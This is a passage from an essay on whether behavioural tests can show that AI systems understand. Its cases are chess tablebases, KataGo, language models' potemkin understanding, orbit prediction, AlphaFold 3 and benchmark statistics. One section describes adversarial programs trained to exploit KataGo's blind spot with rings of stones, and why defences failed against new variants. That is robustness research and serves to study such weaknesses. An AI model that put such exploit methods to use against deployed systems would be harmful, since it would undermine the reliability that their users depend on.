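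The main lesson for the criterion is that an observer has to decide which agent is being tested. The man can answer questions in Chinese with the rulebook but not without it, and even with it he can't say in English what he has just written. If the domain is Chinese conversation, then by the criterion the man and rulebook together understand it, but the man alone does not. Searle would reject the first conclusion, because he thinks understanding requires the symbols to mean something to whoever uses them. Someone who sees understanding as a cluster of abilities doesn't have that reason to reject it.

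### An oracle that explains nothing

In 1997 the physicist David Deutsch imagined an alien visitor giving us an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but offers no explanations. He thinks that we would still need theories, and that science is therefore about more than prediction. Given a spaceship's design, the oracle could tell us that the ship would explode on take-off, but not why or how to design a better one.

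One reply is to ask the oracle more questions. Would the ship explode with a thicker fuel pipe, or on a warmer day? If only the thicker pipe prevents the explosion, we learn that the explosion depends on the pipe's thickness. On Woodward's account, an explanation must provide this kind of information. An oracle that answered every "what if" question would therefore supply much of what an explanation does.

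It would still leave us with a lot to do. Suppose the ship has 30 parts, each of which comes in two versions. If changing one part would fix the fault, 30 questions are enough to find it. If the fix needs a particular pair of changes, there are 435 pairs to try. Asking about every possible design would take 2^30 questions, more than a billion. A good engineer would try the fuel system first and need only a few questions. Someone also has to realize that these 30 parts are the things worth varying, and to notice that a thousand separate answers follow from one law.

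Whether the oracle understands spaceships better than we do depends partly on which tasks we count. If the tasks are only to predict the results of experiments, the oracle beats everyone. If they also include designing a ship that flies, the oracle can't do that alone. A simple program could find a working design by asking the oracle about all billion designs, but we would have no more reason to say that the program understands spaceships than that a tablebase understands chess.

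### Can behaviour be evidence of understanding at all?

Generalising from cases like these, Konigsberg (2026) argues in *Beyond Behavior* that behavioural tests alone cannot establish that a system reasons or understands. A test reveals an output but not which of the possible mechanisms produced it. The system might have reasoned its way to the answer, memorised it, or responded to a superficial clue. Konigsberg therefore thinks better tests of the same kind won't help, and he wants researchers to combine behavioural evidence with evidence about the process inside the system.

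He gives the example of adding an irrelevant sentence to grade-school mathematics problems. In 2023 researchers found that this lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and other models, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. The models' scores on the original problems had not revealed this weakness. He says someone who could do the arithmetic would not be confused by a remark about books on a shelf.

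The functional reply is that this experiment was itself a behavioural test, since the researchers changed the questions and looked at the answers. A single output could have come from any mechanism in M(o), but many answers together leave only the mechanisms that could have produced all of them. Suppose one system has memorised the answers to 95 of the 100 questions on a four-option test, and another can work out 95% of questions like these. They will score about the same on that test. On 100 new questions, the memoriser will get about 25 right by guessing, and the other system will get about 95.

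Konigsberg's argument is convincing against inferring understanding from one test score. It is less convincing against behavioural evidence in general, because he counts some behavioural tests as evidence about process, such as altering the questions or checking whether a skill carries over to new problems. He also praises a 1971 experiment by Shepard and Metzler in which people judged whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Their response time rose steadily, by about one second for every 60 degrees of rotation, which suggested that they were turning the object in their minds. Response time is also behaviour, though a record of right and wrong answers would not have shown it.

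The functional reply can't distinguish two mechanisms that would behave alike in every test anyone could run. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, sides with Turing, holding that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a system to be intelligent. Block would insist that there is still a fact about whether the system thinks. An observer who only wants to know whether to rely on the next answer can leave that question open. But no observer can ask everything, so looking inside a system may still help predict its answers to questions nobody has asked, as it did in the preeclampsia diagnosis experiment.

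### Four controls

Turing compared his test to an oral exam, used to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Rapaport contrasts aggressive probing with friendly conversation, in which a judge may not be trying to catch the system out. The cases above suggest four controls that would make the probing more useful.

- **Equal information.** Give the observer the same facts as the agent, and cut the agent off from outside help. This removes the explanation that the agent was merely better placed. The eyewitness loses her advantage, and Jones loses his when someone takes away one of his boards.
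- **Unseen questions.** Ask questions that the agent cannot have met, ideally ones written after its training or programming ended. This removes the explanation that it had the answers to those particular questions in store, as an encyclopedia does.
- **Altered questions.** Change a detail that should change the answer, or one that shouldn't. This removes the explanation that the agent is applying a fixed routine to anything that looks familiar. If three shirts dry on a line in an hour, six shirts also take an hour, but a routine that multiplies will give two.
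- **Limits on memory and computation.** Allow the agent much less storage than a full list of answers would take, and too little time to try every possibility. This removes the explanation that it has stored or searched everything, as Block's machine and the spaceship program do.

No single control is enough. Jones would pass a test on unseen positions because the grandmasters he copies can handle them, and he would pass under a memory limit because his method needs almost no memory.

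### Applying the controls to a tablebase

Giving both players equal information makes no difference if it means showing them the board, since both can already see it. But if the table also counts as information, Browne could have won his ending by looking up each move. A beginner could have done the same, and neither would have understood the ending any better.

Unseen questions also fail to reveal that the answers come from a table. An examiner can invent a seven-piece position that has never occurred in a game, but the table already contains it, along with every other position in its domain. The table has no entry for a position with eight pieces, but a defender of the tablebase could fairly say that this lies outside the domain.

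The table does badly when the rules change. Suppose stalemate, which is normally a draw, counts as a win for the player who forces it. A grandmaster would quickly see that many drawn endings with an extra pawn are now wins. The table would still list them as draws. A programmer could build a new table, but then the programmer would be the one adapting to the new rule.

A tight enough memory limit rules out the table. The seven-piece tables cover more than 400 trillion positions in less than 20 terabytes, so a one-megabyte limit would exclude them, but it would still allow a table for king and pawn against king. That table covers 2 choices of who moves next, 64 squares for each king and only 24 for the pawn, because the left and right halves of the board are mirror images. The resulting 2 × 64 × 64 × 24 = 196,608 arrangements fit into about 25 kilobytes at one bit each. The examiner therefore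 has to set the limit according to the size of the domain. Computing time needs a limit too, or a small program could work out the missing results during the game.

So the tablebase passes the first two controls and fails the other two, and its perfect play is poor evidence that it understands endgames. The pocket calculator is harder to rule out. If the domain is the multiplication of ten-digit numbers, it needs no extra information, handles pairs it has never been given, gives the right answer when a digit changes, and uses very little memory. It fails only when a question goes beyond multiplication, like the one about the shirts. An observer must either accept that the calculator understands multiplication in some thin sense, or decide that understanding multiplication includes knowing when to multiply and widen the domain before the test begins.

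## Do systems that outperform people understand what they are doing?

People know how a tablebase or a pocket calculator gets its answers, because people wrote the procedure. A neural network is harder to judge. Its developers write a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and nobody can tell how it does so just by reading those numbers. Researchers therefore often test a strong network on tasks that are similar to the ones it excels at but that its training did not reward.

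### A Go program that loses to a bad player

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo is a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations. With about 4,000 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

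Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) asked in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* whether a program as strong as KataGo could still have exploitable weaknesses. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network for the reply to any move, but had no access to the numbers inside the network.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules of computer Go gave the adversary more points. This worked only when KataGo played with little or no search, and one could dismiss it as a technicality. So the team barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained another adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring.

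The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version of KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move. When KataGo had ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before it lost the ring. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activity differed sharply in a few places in one layer. This shows roughly where the mistake arises, but not what the network is calculating there.

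The adversary plays Go badly. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. If winning showed a better understanding of Go, the ranking of the three would be circular. The adversary also beats KataGo reliably, which professionals could not do before they learned its trick. By the criterion, it would understand Go better than they did, unless the observer narrows the domain from "Go" to "beating KataGo".

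People can learn the adversary's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

### Defences that work only against known attacks

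In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to use positions with such rings as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version using 4,096 steps per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on known attacks. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third was a new Go program that used a different type of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual type learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups.

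| Defence | New attack | Defender's search steps per move | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Training on known attacks, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
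| Different network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, as the 4% shows, but none held against every new attacker. The program with the different network also lost to rings, so the usual type of network cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, since a program that only plays itself may never meet an opponent that tries this kind of attack. Their tests date from 2024 and do not establish whether a later program would resist.

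A Go player who loses one ring of stones learns that rings can be captured, and applies the lesson to larger rings and to rings with different stones inside. KataGo's training included many examples of such rings, and it learned to handle those, but it still loses to slightly different ones. This is good evidence that the network lacks the general idea that rings can be captured.

### Defining a concept and using it

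People can usually understand more than they can produce. Most readers, for example, can follow a novel they could not have written. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that AI models may be able to produce text and images without a matching ability to understand them. Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that GPT-4 and other models frequently gave wrong answers when the researchers asked them about AI-generated text or images. The results varied with the task.

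Ananya also describes tests that altered a familiar rule. In one, GPT-4 had to add numbers in base 9, where 27 plus 62 is 100. It did better than chance but far worse than in base 10. Someone who understands carrying needs only to carry at nine instead of ten.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why exams work for people and may not work for models. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and examiners can design questions to catch those. Suppose the correct definition of a haiku is a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and everyone who gets it wrong thinks either that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables or that any three-line poem counts. An examiner then needs to ask only whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, because only people with the correct definition will say no.

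Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions like this a keystone. Let f* be the correct way of sorting examples, and F the set of all the ways people sort them. A set of questions S is a keystone if any f in F that agrees with f* on S agrees with f* everywhere. This guarantee covers only members of F. A system outside F, such as one that accepted 5-7-5 poems only if they mentioned the weather, would also reject the 5-8-5 poem and pass the exam. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after villages that were only façades, if it answers a keystone correctly but makes mistakes elsewhere.

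To look for such cases, the team asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

- When they had to produce an example that met certain conditions, they failed 40% of the time.
- When they had to edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, they also failed 40% of the time.
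- When they had to say whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 27.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. (The published rate is 55%, because the researchers double it so that guessing scores 100%.)

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then filled in a line of a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

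A further test measured consistency and needed no answer key. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, in about 1.5%. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself in only about 2% of cases but failed 52% of the editing tasks, so its use of the concepts was consistent but unreliable.

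The study's weak point is its claim that people who understand a concept would not make these mistakes. The researchers support it with examples rather than a human control group. The rhyming examples are convincing, but some tasks asked whether Reddit posts showed a particular psychological bias, and plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably misjudge a messy real case. In another analysis, the team required correct classifications as well as a correct definition before predicting that a model understood, and this improved the predictions only modestly. However, they counted a model as understanding only if it got ten further questions right, and a model that answers 95% of questions correctly would do that only 60% of the time.

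All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so we cannot assume that 2026 models fail at the same rates. The argument about keystones still applies to any system whose mistakes differ from people's.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out in the 17th century that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained why, using laws of motion and a law for the force between two bodies. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's laws both predict where a planet will be, but Newton's laws also apply to problems other than orbits.

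Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for solar systems outside the training data accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planetary positions (R² > 0.9999).

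They then gave it a little data from a new task and looked at how it filled in the rest. Many rules fit a small amount of data, so a learner's choice among them reveals what it tends to assume. A learner that had absorbed Newton's laws should easily pick up the force on a planet, which follows from the masses and the distance:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The team trained the network further on the true forces at 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system, but it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five formulas left out distance. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities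 directly led to Newton's formula each time.

That comparison may have been partly unfair. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so a network given only positions is unlikely to infer the mass. This could explain formulas that get the planet's mass wrong, but not formulas that omit distance, which anyone can calculate from two positions.

In experiments with the board game Othello, the same team found a clue to what networks learn instead. Networks trained on lists of moves usually proposed legal moves. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. It seems to have tracked only as much of the board as its original task required.

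In *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply to the work on orbits, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and in its internal map a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. A network with such a poor map cannot measure distances well, let alone find a law that depends on them.

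Liu and colleagues gave their network actual coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how much of the past it could see. Newton's laws need very little, because for a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The two positions show how the planet is moving, and the force determines the acceleration. When the network was given a long stretch of the orbit, it fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. When it was given only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the forces.

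So transformers can learn something Newtonian, and the earlier failure reflects how the researchers set up the task. The original network still had no usable law of gravity, even though it predicted orbits extremely well. Liu and colleagues also simplified the problem to one planet and a sun of fixed mass, and they showed the network only the recent past because they already knew that Newton's laws need nothing more. Someone looking for an unknown law would not know which limits to set.

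### A molecule that stays in a ruined pocket

Many medicines work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar systems predict the protein's shape and where a small molecule will sit on it. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of molecules within two ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their true position, compared with 38% for the best earlier system. When the pocket was specified in advance, AlphaFold 3 reached over 93% and a conventional physics-based program reached about 60%.

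Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, asked whether such systems succeed because they have learned how atoms attract and repel one another. They took a protein that binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, and altered the building blocks that line its pocket in three ways:

1. They replaced them all with glycine, the smallest building block, which removed most of what had held the ATP in place.
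2. They replaced them all with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket completely.
3. They replaced each one with a building block that has very different properties.

AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems all still placed the ATP in the pocket after the first change. After the second, two of them still placed it entirely inside, and several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The ATP protein was in the systems' training data, so the researchers repeated the test with a protein that was not. Three of the four systems had placed that protein's molecule correctly before the changes, and they predicted nearly the same position afterward.

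The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 combinations of protein and molecule. After each kind of change, it still placed the molecule in its original position in more than half of the combinations it had originally predicted correctly. Its confidence score was little help in spotting these errors. Among predictions with a score above 80, between 42% and 52% still had the molecule in its original position, compared with 78% when the pocket was intact.

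Nobody had measured where the molecules go in these altered proteins, so the test relies on what physics leads chemists to expect. This matters most for the glycine test, since a molecule might still cling weakly to an empty pocket, and much less when the pocket is full. The systems did show some sensitivity to chemistry. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a sugar one at a time, making it bulkier and less able to bind, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of its pocket, and a system called Chai-1 moved it out at once.

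*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that the accuracy of these systems depends strongly on how similar a case is to their training data, which supports the suspicion that they rely on familiar patterns. Yet a model can miss some of the physics and still be very useful. According to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, researchers who used structures predicted by the older AlphaFold 2 to search for new binding molecules found about as many as those who used experimental structures, and the molecules were about as good.

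### Look-ahead inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network of Leela Chess Zero, the program that gave inconsistent ratings to rotated positions. The network can choose a move without the program's usual search. The paper tests whether it relies only on rules of thumb, as failures like those ratings might suggest, or has learned to consider future moves.

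Researchers tested the chess network Leela on tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead. In one test, they changed the network's activity at a single square and measured the effect on its choice of move. Squares that would matter only later in the solution had an unusually large effect. They also found parts of the network that pass information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones. In another test, a simple program that read only the network's activity could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, in positions where Leela had found a single best line. This result alone would show only that the network contained the information, but the first test shows that the network was using it.

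*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines of play. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. Both studies therefore show that the network sometimes looks ahead, but not that it always does.

A network might also look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles where Leela's network fails to settle on the solution, and concluded that learned preferences override its look-ahead. Queloz and Beckmann's warning about language models seems to apply here, since a shallower procedure can override a sound one in the same system. If so, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the system lacks the ability.

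### No understanding, or understanding with strange gaps?

One reading of these experiments is that the systems never understood their domains. KataGo would not need separate training for each kind of ring if it understood what keeps a group of stones alive. If AlphaFold 3 understood why molecules bind, it would not place a molecule where there is no room for it. On this reading, high scores show only that the test questions resembled the training data.

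The other reading is that the systems understand a great deal but have gaps where people do not. Human experts fail on odd cases too. Walter Browne could not beat a tablebase in a won ending, and in 2006 the world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz. Nobody concluded that either man didn't understand chess. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) similarly warn in *Position* that failing to find an ability does not establish that it is absent. They draw this lesson from research on animals, where scientists have often missed abilities because they used the wrong test.

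The human experts' mistakes are only partly comparable to KataGo's. Browne's ending was hard, and Kramnik would have seen his slip at once if someone had pointed it out. KataGo lost to the same trick in 97 games out of 100, and training on examples of the trick protected it only until somebody varied it. A mistake that persists after correction is better evidence of a missing idea than a lapse by someone who normally gets such things right.

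But lacking one idea doesn't prove that KataGo lacks the others. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many to store, and KataGo plays better than any professional in nearly all the positions that come up in ordinary games. By Shieber's argument, it must use some of the game's structure. The look-ahead in Leela's network is direct evidence that a related program does this, and researchers have taught grandmasters chess concepts extracted from another, AlphaZero. Anyone who says that KataGo understands nothing about Go would have to hold that understanding requires something besides abilities, such as experience.

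The first reading is stronger for the orbits. The network's excellent predictions were never good evidence for the claim that it had learned Newton's laws, because Kepler's ellipses would have produced the same predictions. The protein models fall somewhere in between. They respond to some chemical changes but ignore others that should be decisive, so their record is a reason to trust them on proteins like those they have seen, but little reason to trust them on a pocket not found in nature.

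Whether KataGo understands Go better than an amateur also depends on the domain. It does by a wide margin if the domain is ordinary games. But the full set of legal positions includes some in which the amateur can see that a ring of stones is about to be captured while KataGo is 99% sure of winning. Over that domain, neither understands Go better under the stricter rule, which requires the better agent to manage everything the other can and more.

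## How many questions does such a test need, and what does a failure show?

A sample of ordinary Go games would probably not have exposed KataGo's trouble with rings, because strong players rarely build them. An observer who can't ask about every case has to pick some and judge how much the answers show about the rest.

### A passing grade and no ridiculous answers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding by how well an agent answers questions. The examiner first states a scope, which is a set of questions together with how likely each one is to come up. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". The agent understands the subject if it meets two conditions:

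- Its average score over the scope reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7.
- Its chance of giving a ridiculous answer is negligible, for example below 1 in 1,000.

The agent may still make ordinary mistakes. For a mechanic, blaming the battery when the terminals are corroded is an ordinary mistake, but recommending new tyres for a car that won't start is ridiculous. "I don't know" also counts as an answer. It might score 0 for "what is 1 + 1?", but it is currently the best answer to "does P equal NP?"

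Leyton-Brown and Shoham don't require the rate of ridiculous answers to be zero. People who understand a subject occasionally give such answers too, and no finite number of questions could show that an agent never will.

They concluded in 2024 that language models passed in narrow scopes, such as naming capital cities, but not in larger ones. They based this on an example and on general experience with the models of the time, and did not run the full test. Their statistics are useful even to someone who rejects that conclusion or who, like Block, denies that good answers amount to understanding.

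### Where the number 299 comes from

Suppose an examiner wants to show that an agent gives ridiculous answers less than 1% of the time. The examiner draws n questions at random from the scope, and none of the answers is ridiculous.

1. If the true rate were 1%, the agent would get through any one question safely with probability 0.99.
2. It would get through all n with probability 0.99^n.
3. This probability is 5% or less when n is at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07.
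4. The smallest whole number that meets this condition is 299.

A rate above 1% would make a clean run even less likely. So 299 clean answers show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. This means that an agent with a rate of 1% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the examiner had reason to believe beforehand.

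The test needs 473 questions if the examiner allows one ridiculous answer, and 628 if the examiner allows two. If none are allowed, the number of questions needed is roughly 3 divided by the maximum acceptable rate of ridiculous answers, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest a stricter limit of about 0.05%, at which an agent would have a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without saying anything ridiculous. Showing that an agent meets this limit requires nearly 6,000 questions with no ridiculous answers.

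Estimating an average score takes fewer questions than testing for ridiculous answers. By their calculation, an average of 0.9 on 100 questions shows, at 95% confidence, that the true average is above 0.81. The same average on 10,000 questions raises that bound to 0.89. Their rule of thumb is 1,000 questions for the average and 10,000 for ridiculous answers. No person could sit a 10,000-question exam, though an AI system could. If a human marker costs $10 an answer, the examiner would spend $100,000, and would have to spend it again after each retraining.

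All these bounds assume that future questions come from the same source as the test questions. If KataGo played 299 positions from ordinary Go games without a blunder, that would show little about how it plays against its adversary. Leyton-Brown and Shoham mention a related danger, that an examiner may leave out questions that seem too obvious to ask. They doubt this is serious, since an agent without common sense should eventually fail on harder questions too. However, KataGo beats professionals while missing something an amateur can see.

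### How an explanation could shorten the test

Leyton-Brown and Shoham think an examiner could ask fewer questions if the agent also explained its answers. Suppose half the questions in a scope are about multiplication and half are about literature. The agent answers one multiplication question and states the procedure it used. If the procedure is correct, the examiner can credit the agent with all the other multiplication questions and spend the rest of the test on literature.

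The literature answers now make up only half of the total, so any uncertainty about them counts half as much. The examiner would normally need four times as many questions to halve the uncertainty about an average, and would need twice as many to halve the upper limit on ridiculous answers after a clean run. Each literature question is therefore worth about four questions from the original mixture for estimating the average, and about two for setting the upper limit.

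Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that the saving in questions depends on two assumptions. The agent must have actually used the procedure it described, and it must use that procedure reliably on all the other questions the procedure covers. The second assumption failed when GPT-4o explained the rhyme scheme of its poem correctly and then broke it. They therefore accept only precise procedures, such as computer code or an equation. If the agent provides code, the examiner can run it on the other questions instead of assuming that the agent would follow it.

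### The agent and the observer on the same 100 questions

These tests measure one agent against a fixed standard, whereas the criterion compares an agent with an observer. The simplest way to do that is to give both the same 100 questions, drawn at random from a scope fixed in advance, and mark them against known answers. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Observer right | Observer wrong |
|---|---|---|
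| Agent right | 45 | 30 |
| Agent wrong | 5 | 20 |

On 65 questions the two did equally well or equally badly, so these questions don't help to separate them. The sign test uses only the other 35. If the agent and the observer were equally able, each of these would be as likely to go to one as to the other, like the toss of a coin. The probability of the agent winning 30 or more is

[C(35,0) + C(35,1) + … + C(35,5)] / 2^35 = 384,168 / 34,359,738,368,

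or about 1 in 90,000. Here C(35,k) is the number of ways in which the observer could win exactly k of the 35. The agent scored 75 and the observer 50, and the 95% margin of error on that difference of 25 points is about 10 points either way.

A much smaller test can be enough if the questions are well chosen. If the agent wins five questions and the observer wins none, the chance of that result under equal ability is 1 in 32. But 100 questions that are all too easy or all too hard may not separate the two. The calculation assumes the questions are unrelated. If the mechanic wins 30 times because every question depends on knowing what the same fault code means, the result is closer to one win than to 30.

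The five questions that only the observer got right may mean very little. If each question had four options, an observer who guessed blindly at the 25 questions the agent missed would get about six right. The agent may also have missed some questions it would normally answer correctly, or the marker may have had the wrong answer.

They could also mean that the observer knows something the agent doesn't, like the driver who knows how her car behaves on ice. Under the stricter rule, the agent would then not understand the whole domain better than the observer. To find out, the examiner can ask both of them new questions on the same topics as those five, without multiple-choice options.

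### Writing questions that observers cannot answer

Somebody has to write and mark questions that the observer can't answer. For GPQA, a science test from the early 2020s, specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Other people who had or were working towards PhDs in a question's field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question.

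The non-experts play the role of the observer in this test. They had nearly all the published information that the experts had, which removes much of the experts' information advantage. Guessing alone would have given them a score of 25%. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, their score of 34% means they knew only about 12% of the answers, because 0.12 + 0.88 / 4 = 0.34.

AI developers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the test came out. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on September 1, 2026, with 95.45%, equivalent to 189 of the 198 questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the scores now leave little room for improvement.

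Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists human scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts next to the Diamond subset, but those scores are for the full set. labindex, a website that collects benchmark results, reports an expert score of 81.3% on Diamond. Since the organisers kept only questions that most non-experts had missed, a low non-expert score on Diamond is partly a result of that selection. A fair figure would require testing new non-experts whose answers were not used to choose the questions.

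The best AI systems still outscore the experts on either figure, and they outscore the non-experts by far more than selection could plausibly explain. By the criterion, they understand these parts of science better than a clever outsider with a web browser, unless their success has another source. The questions have been public for years and may have been in the models' training data.

### When the answer key is wrong

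The experts who write such questions also make mistakes. According to labindex, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of GPQA Diamond questions may be invalid. This second-hand figure would mean about 16 questions, more than the nine that the top model missed. If the official answers to all 16 were wrong, an agent that knew every true answer would score 92%. To score higher, an agent would have to give some of the same wrong answers, perhaps because it had seen them.

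FrontierMath, a set of original problems by expert mathematicians, needed a larger correction. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people reviewed the flags, Epoch AI published a new version on June 12 that addressed errors in 42% of problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

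Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose but their ranking stayed broadly the same. We would expect this if errors in the answer key had made all the strong models lose points on the same problems. An observer who can't solve the problems loses no points this way, so a faulty answer key makes the gap between agent and observer look smaller than it is.

When an agent is strong, it can be hard to tell whether the agent or the answer key is wrong. Suppose an agent gets 95% of 1,000 questions right, the answer key is right on 90%, their errors are independent, and they give different answers whenever both are wrong.

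- On 45 questions the agent is wrong and the key is right.
- On 95 questions the agent is right and the key is wrong.
- On 5 questions both are wrong, in different ways.

When the agent and the answer key disagree, the key is about twice as likely as the agent to be wrong. An observer who trusted the key would still put the agent's accuracy at 85.5%. The remedy is to have specialists review the disagreements, although this won't catch mistakes that the agent and the key share.

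FrontierMath has another weakness as a test of unseen questions. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Failing to show an ability and lacking it

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes a system's performance on a particular test from its capability, the underlying ability we infer from that performance. Dogs clearly have some intelligence, but a dog would probably score zero on a written intelligence test. Because the dog can't read, we can't infer anything about its intelligence from that score.

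The rules for FrontierMath allow similar failures. A model must submit its answer as a short computer program that runs within 30 seconds. It can read and write only a limited amount of text while working on a problem, and it gets no point if it reaches the limit before submitting an answer. A model could therefore score zero on a problem because it reasoned wrongly, because it was reasoning correctly but reached the text limit, or because it knew the answer but wrote a program that ran too slowly.

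A test gives a lower bound on an agent's ability. If an agent answers enough hard questions that luck, hints and memorised answers are not plausible explanations, it can answer such questions. If it fails, it may still do better under conditions nobody has tried, such as a reworded question, a few worked examples, more time or better tools. Researchers call the effort to get an agent to show an ability "elicitation".

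A failure still counts as evidence, and it counts for more if the agent had a good opportunity to succeed. Suppose an observer thinks an agent has a 50% chance of having an ability, and an agent without it always fails. If an agent with the ability would pass a well-designed test 90% of the time, one failure lowers that probability to 9%. If it would pass a clumsy test only 30% of the time, one failure lowers the probability only to 41%. Ten unrelated failures on clumsy tests would lower it to about 3%, but if the same confusing instruction caused them all, they count for little more than one.

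KataGo's losses to its adversary are strong evidence, because they continued even when KataGo could search for far longer than it needs to beat professionals.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham treat failure as more decisive. Under their procedure, 10 ridiculous answers in 1,000 questions are enough to conclude that an agent doesn't understand the subject, at least if the limit on the rate of such answers is near 0.05%. One ridiculous answer in 100 questions is the same rate but too little evidence for a conclusion. This fits with the idea of a lower bound, because their verdict applies only to the agent as the examiner tested it. Someone who has to use the system with the same instructions and tools can rely on that verdict, but it doesn't show what the system could do with better ones.

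### A pass sets a floor

In the October preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) tries to prove that the examiner's own abilities also limit what a test can show. Mahran describes an agent by its discrimination, meaning which inputs it can tell apart.

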